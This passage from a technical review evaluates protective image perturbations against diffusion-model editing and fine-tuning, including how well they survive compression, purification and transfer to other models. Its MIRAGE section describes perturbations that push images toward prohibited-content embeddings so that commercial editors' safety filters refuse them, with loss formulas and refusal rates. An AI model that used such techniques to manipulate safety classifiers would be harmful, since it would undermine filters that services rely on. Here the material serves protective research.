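| MetaCloak | 0.321 | 0.338 | 0.339 | 0.323 |
| PDM, trained without processing | 0.100 | 0.209 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.165 |

PhotoGuard was the strongest of the older methods on unprocessed pictures, but ordinary compression removed almost all of its protection. MetaCloak was much weaker at first but lost very little, so it protected better than PhotoGuard after any of these processing steps. PDM also kept most of its effect. Scores for unprotected pictures varied by about 0.02 across these columns, so small differences between methods mean little.

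Regenerating the pictures with another image model removed nearly all the protection. Across two such procedures, face scores were between 0.37 and 0.43 for every method, including PDM, compared with 0.39 to 0.41 for unprotected pictures. Style scores for paintings showed the same result.

Several mild processing steps in a row can weaken a perturbation more than a single step. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested 100 portraits before and after compression combined with resizing. One test used a model that turns a portrait and a voice recording into a video. After this processing, the PSNR between videos from protected and clean portraits rose from 18.3 to 21.9 dB with PhotoGuard, and FID fell from 273 to 127. With AdvDM(−), which lowers the training loss, PSNR rose from 16.0 to 22.6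 dB. The videos from protected portraits thus came much closer to those from clean portraits, but did not match them.

DF-RAP, a defence against an older, non-diffusion type of face editor, accounts for compression on social networks. Sun and colleagues found it fairly robust to compression alone. But after compression and resizing together, the LPIPS between edits of protected images and edits of clean ones fell from 0.461 to 0.164.

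Their conclusion that current defences fail under such sequences is stronger than some of their figures support. For FaceLock, a portrait defence that uses a face-recognition network, the same LPIPS fell only from 0.383 to 0.349. But part of the remaining difference may come from the processing itself, because the comparison doesn't include edits of unprotected portraits processed the same way.

### Including the processing in the loss

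An owner can prepare for such changes by computing the loss on processed copies:

maximise E_φ[ L(φ(x + δ)) ] over δ

where φ is a randomly chosen operation, such as compression or resizing. MetaCloak optimises in this way for each picture, and Park and colleagues include the operations in PDM's training. To get around the rounding in JPEG, their program compresses the picture on the forward pass and lets the gradient through unchanged on the way back.

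Training with random processing also helped PDM against operations not used in training. After compression in a different format, WebP, its face score was 0.221, compared with 0.362 for the version trained without processing and 0.437 without protection. The score for unprocessed pictures improved too, from 0.100 to 0.070. Park and colleagues suspect that the random changes keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate's exact weights.

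Regeneration with a diffusion model is harder to include, because the gradient would have to pass through many denoising steps. Yang and colleagues' AntiPure avoids this by attacking the purifier, the model that cleans the picture, instead of the model that is later fine-tuned. They considered both perturbations that survive purification and can still disrupt fine-tuning, and perturbations that make the purifier damage the picture. They chose the second kind because a purifier's output varies more from run to run than a protected picture differs from its original, so a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to survive.

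AntiPure raises the sum of three terms:

L = L_train + ½ · e^(ᾱ_t − 1) · L_freq + ½ · exp( −‖ε_θ(x_t, t_err) − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² )

L_train is the purifier's own training loss, computed on pixels because this kind of purifier has no encoder. It has little effect when used alone, as expected, since pixel-space models resist adversarial perturbations.

L_freq is computed from the finest detail in the purifier's estimate of the clean picture. The program cuts this estimate into small patches, expresses each as a sum of wave patterns, and averages the coefficients of the finest quarter of these patterns. A sigmoid then keeps the result between 0 and 1. The average keeps the coefficients' signs, so raising it pushes every patch towards the same pattern. This would explain the uniform grid that Yang and colleagues describe.

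The third term compares the purifier's noise prediction at the correct timestep t with its prediction at a wrong one, t_err, and is largest when the two are identical. Increasing this term therefore favours pictures on which the purifier makes the same prediction whatever timestep it receives, and so can't adapt its denoising to the amount of noise.

Yang and colleagues protected faces with five methods, purified them, and then fine-tuned on them with DreamBooth. On CelebA-HQ, ISM was 0.611 with AntiPure, between 0.642 and 0.673 with AdvDM, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC, and 0.694 with neither protection nor purification. AntiPure kept more protection than the others, but the generated faces still resembled the real person. It mostly damaged image quality, with a BRISQUE of 43.6 against 31 to 37 for the other methods. AntiPure's perturbation was the least visible of the five when measured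 with the LPIPS network on which Mist scored as less visible than AdvDM, so by that measure its lead does not come from a larger visible change.

Which method protects better depends on how strongly the image is purified. In a separate test on CelebA-HQ, Anti-DreamBooth had the better (lower) ISM after the lightest purification, at 0.602 against AntiPure's 0.636, but AntiPure led after the heaviest, at 0.599 against 0.639. More purification removes Anti-DreamBooth's perturbation but gives AntiPure's more opportunity to cause damage. The paper gives no results for purified, unprotected faces, so the purifier alone may cause some of the damage. AntiPure also needs access to the purifier's weights, and the paper presents it as an addition to other losses, not a replacement.

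### Transfer to other versions of Stable Diffusion

Park and colleagues computed perturbations against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned two other models on the same protected faces. Each row of the table gives the face scores for one model.

| Fine-tuned model | No protection | PhotoGuard | ACE | Anti-DreamBooth | CAAT | AdvDM | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.334 | 0.343 | 0.070 |
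| SD 2.1 | 0.454 | 0.191 | 0.313 | 0.338 | 0.364 | 0.367 | 0.076 |
| SDXL | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.461 |

Nearly all the protection carried over to SD 2.1, which has a different text encoder and a retrained denoiser but works in the same latent space. Only PDM had any effect on SDXL, which also has a different image encoder. This agrees with the evidence that most perturbations work by distorting the latent. ACE lost more protection than the others on SD 2.1, perhaps because it pulls the denoiser's prediction towards an exact target and therefore depends more on the denoiser's weights.

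Resizing, and not only the change of encoder, may explain why the older methods failed on SDXL. SDXL works at a higher resolution, so the training program doubled the width and height of every protected picture, and resizing had already weakened most of these perturbations on SD 1.5. PDM's training included resizing, which may explain part of its advantage, and the table doesn't include a perturbation optimised with the TRP loss alone. Even PDM reduced the face score on SDXL by only 30 per cent.

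### Commercial editors

*MIRAGE* tested whether perturbations made with an open model work on editors whose weights are secret. It computed them against a small open version of FLUX.2 with a budget of 16/255 and sent 148 pictures to OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The first four rows show the share of edits that an AI judge counted as failures, and the last row the share the service refused to make.

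| Method | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, full | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

TDAE, which adds a term to PhotoGuard's loss meant to help the perturbation transfer to other models, did only slightly better. Even these low rates may overstate the effect, because commercial editors sometimes fail on unprotected pictures too, and the table doesn't include results for those. In the examples, the open model's edits are degraded, but the commercial editors' are high-quality. The test did not include AdvDM, ACE or the TRP loss, so it gives direct evidence only about losses on the encoder or the full edit. But the other losses also depend on a particular encoder or denoiser, so there is little reason to expect them to do much better.

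MIRAGE's own loss targets the safety filter that checks a picture before the editor sees it:

maximise Σ_i (1/|T|) · Σ_{y∈T} cos(F_i(x + δ), F_i(y)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ η

T is a set of pictures and captions depicting content that the services prohibit, and the F_i are open models that turn pictures or text into vectors. If the protected picture's vectors are close to those of prohibited content, the service's filter is likely to reject the picture, whatever the instruction. Filters for the same kind of content seem to resemble one another more than editing models do, so the perturbation transfers.

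The method needs a fairly visible change to the image. In a test on 48 portraits, GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok refused 50, 17 and 23 per cent of requests when the perturbation was 4/255. At 8/255 they refused 90, 75 and 77 per cent, and at 16/255 every request failed. Protecting one large picture took 15 minutes. The services can change their filters without notice, and Grok's refusal rate fluctuated considerably during June 2026.

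A false alarm can also inconvenience the owner, because the same services would refuse the owner's own edits and a social network with a similar filter might block the picture. The loss also has no effect on an editor run without a filter. *MIRAGE* therefore tried adding PhotoGuard's loss against one open editor. In the examples, the commercial services refused the pictures and the open editor produced degraded results, but the paper gives no success rates for the combination.
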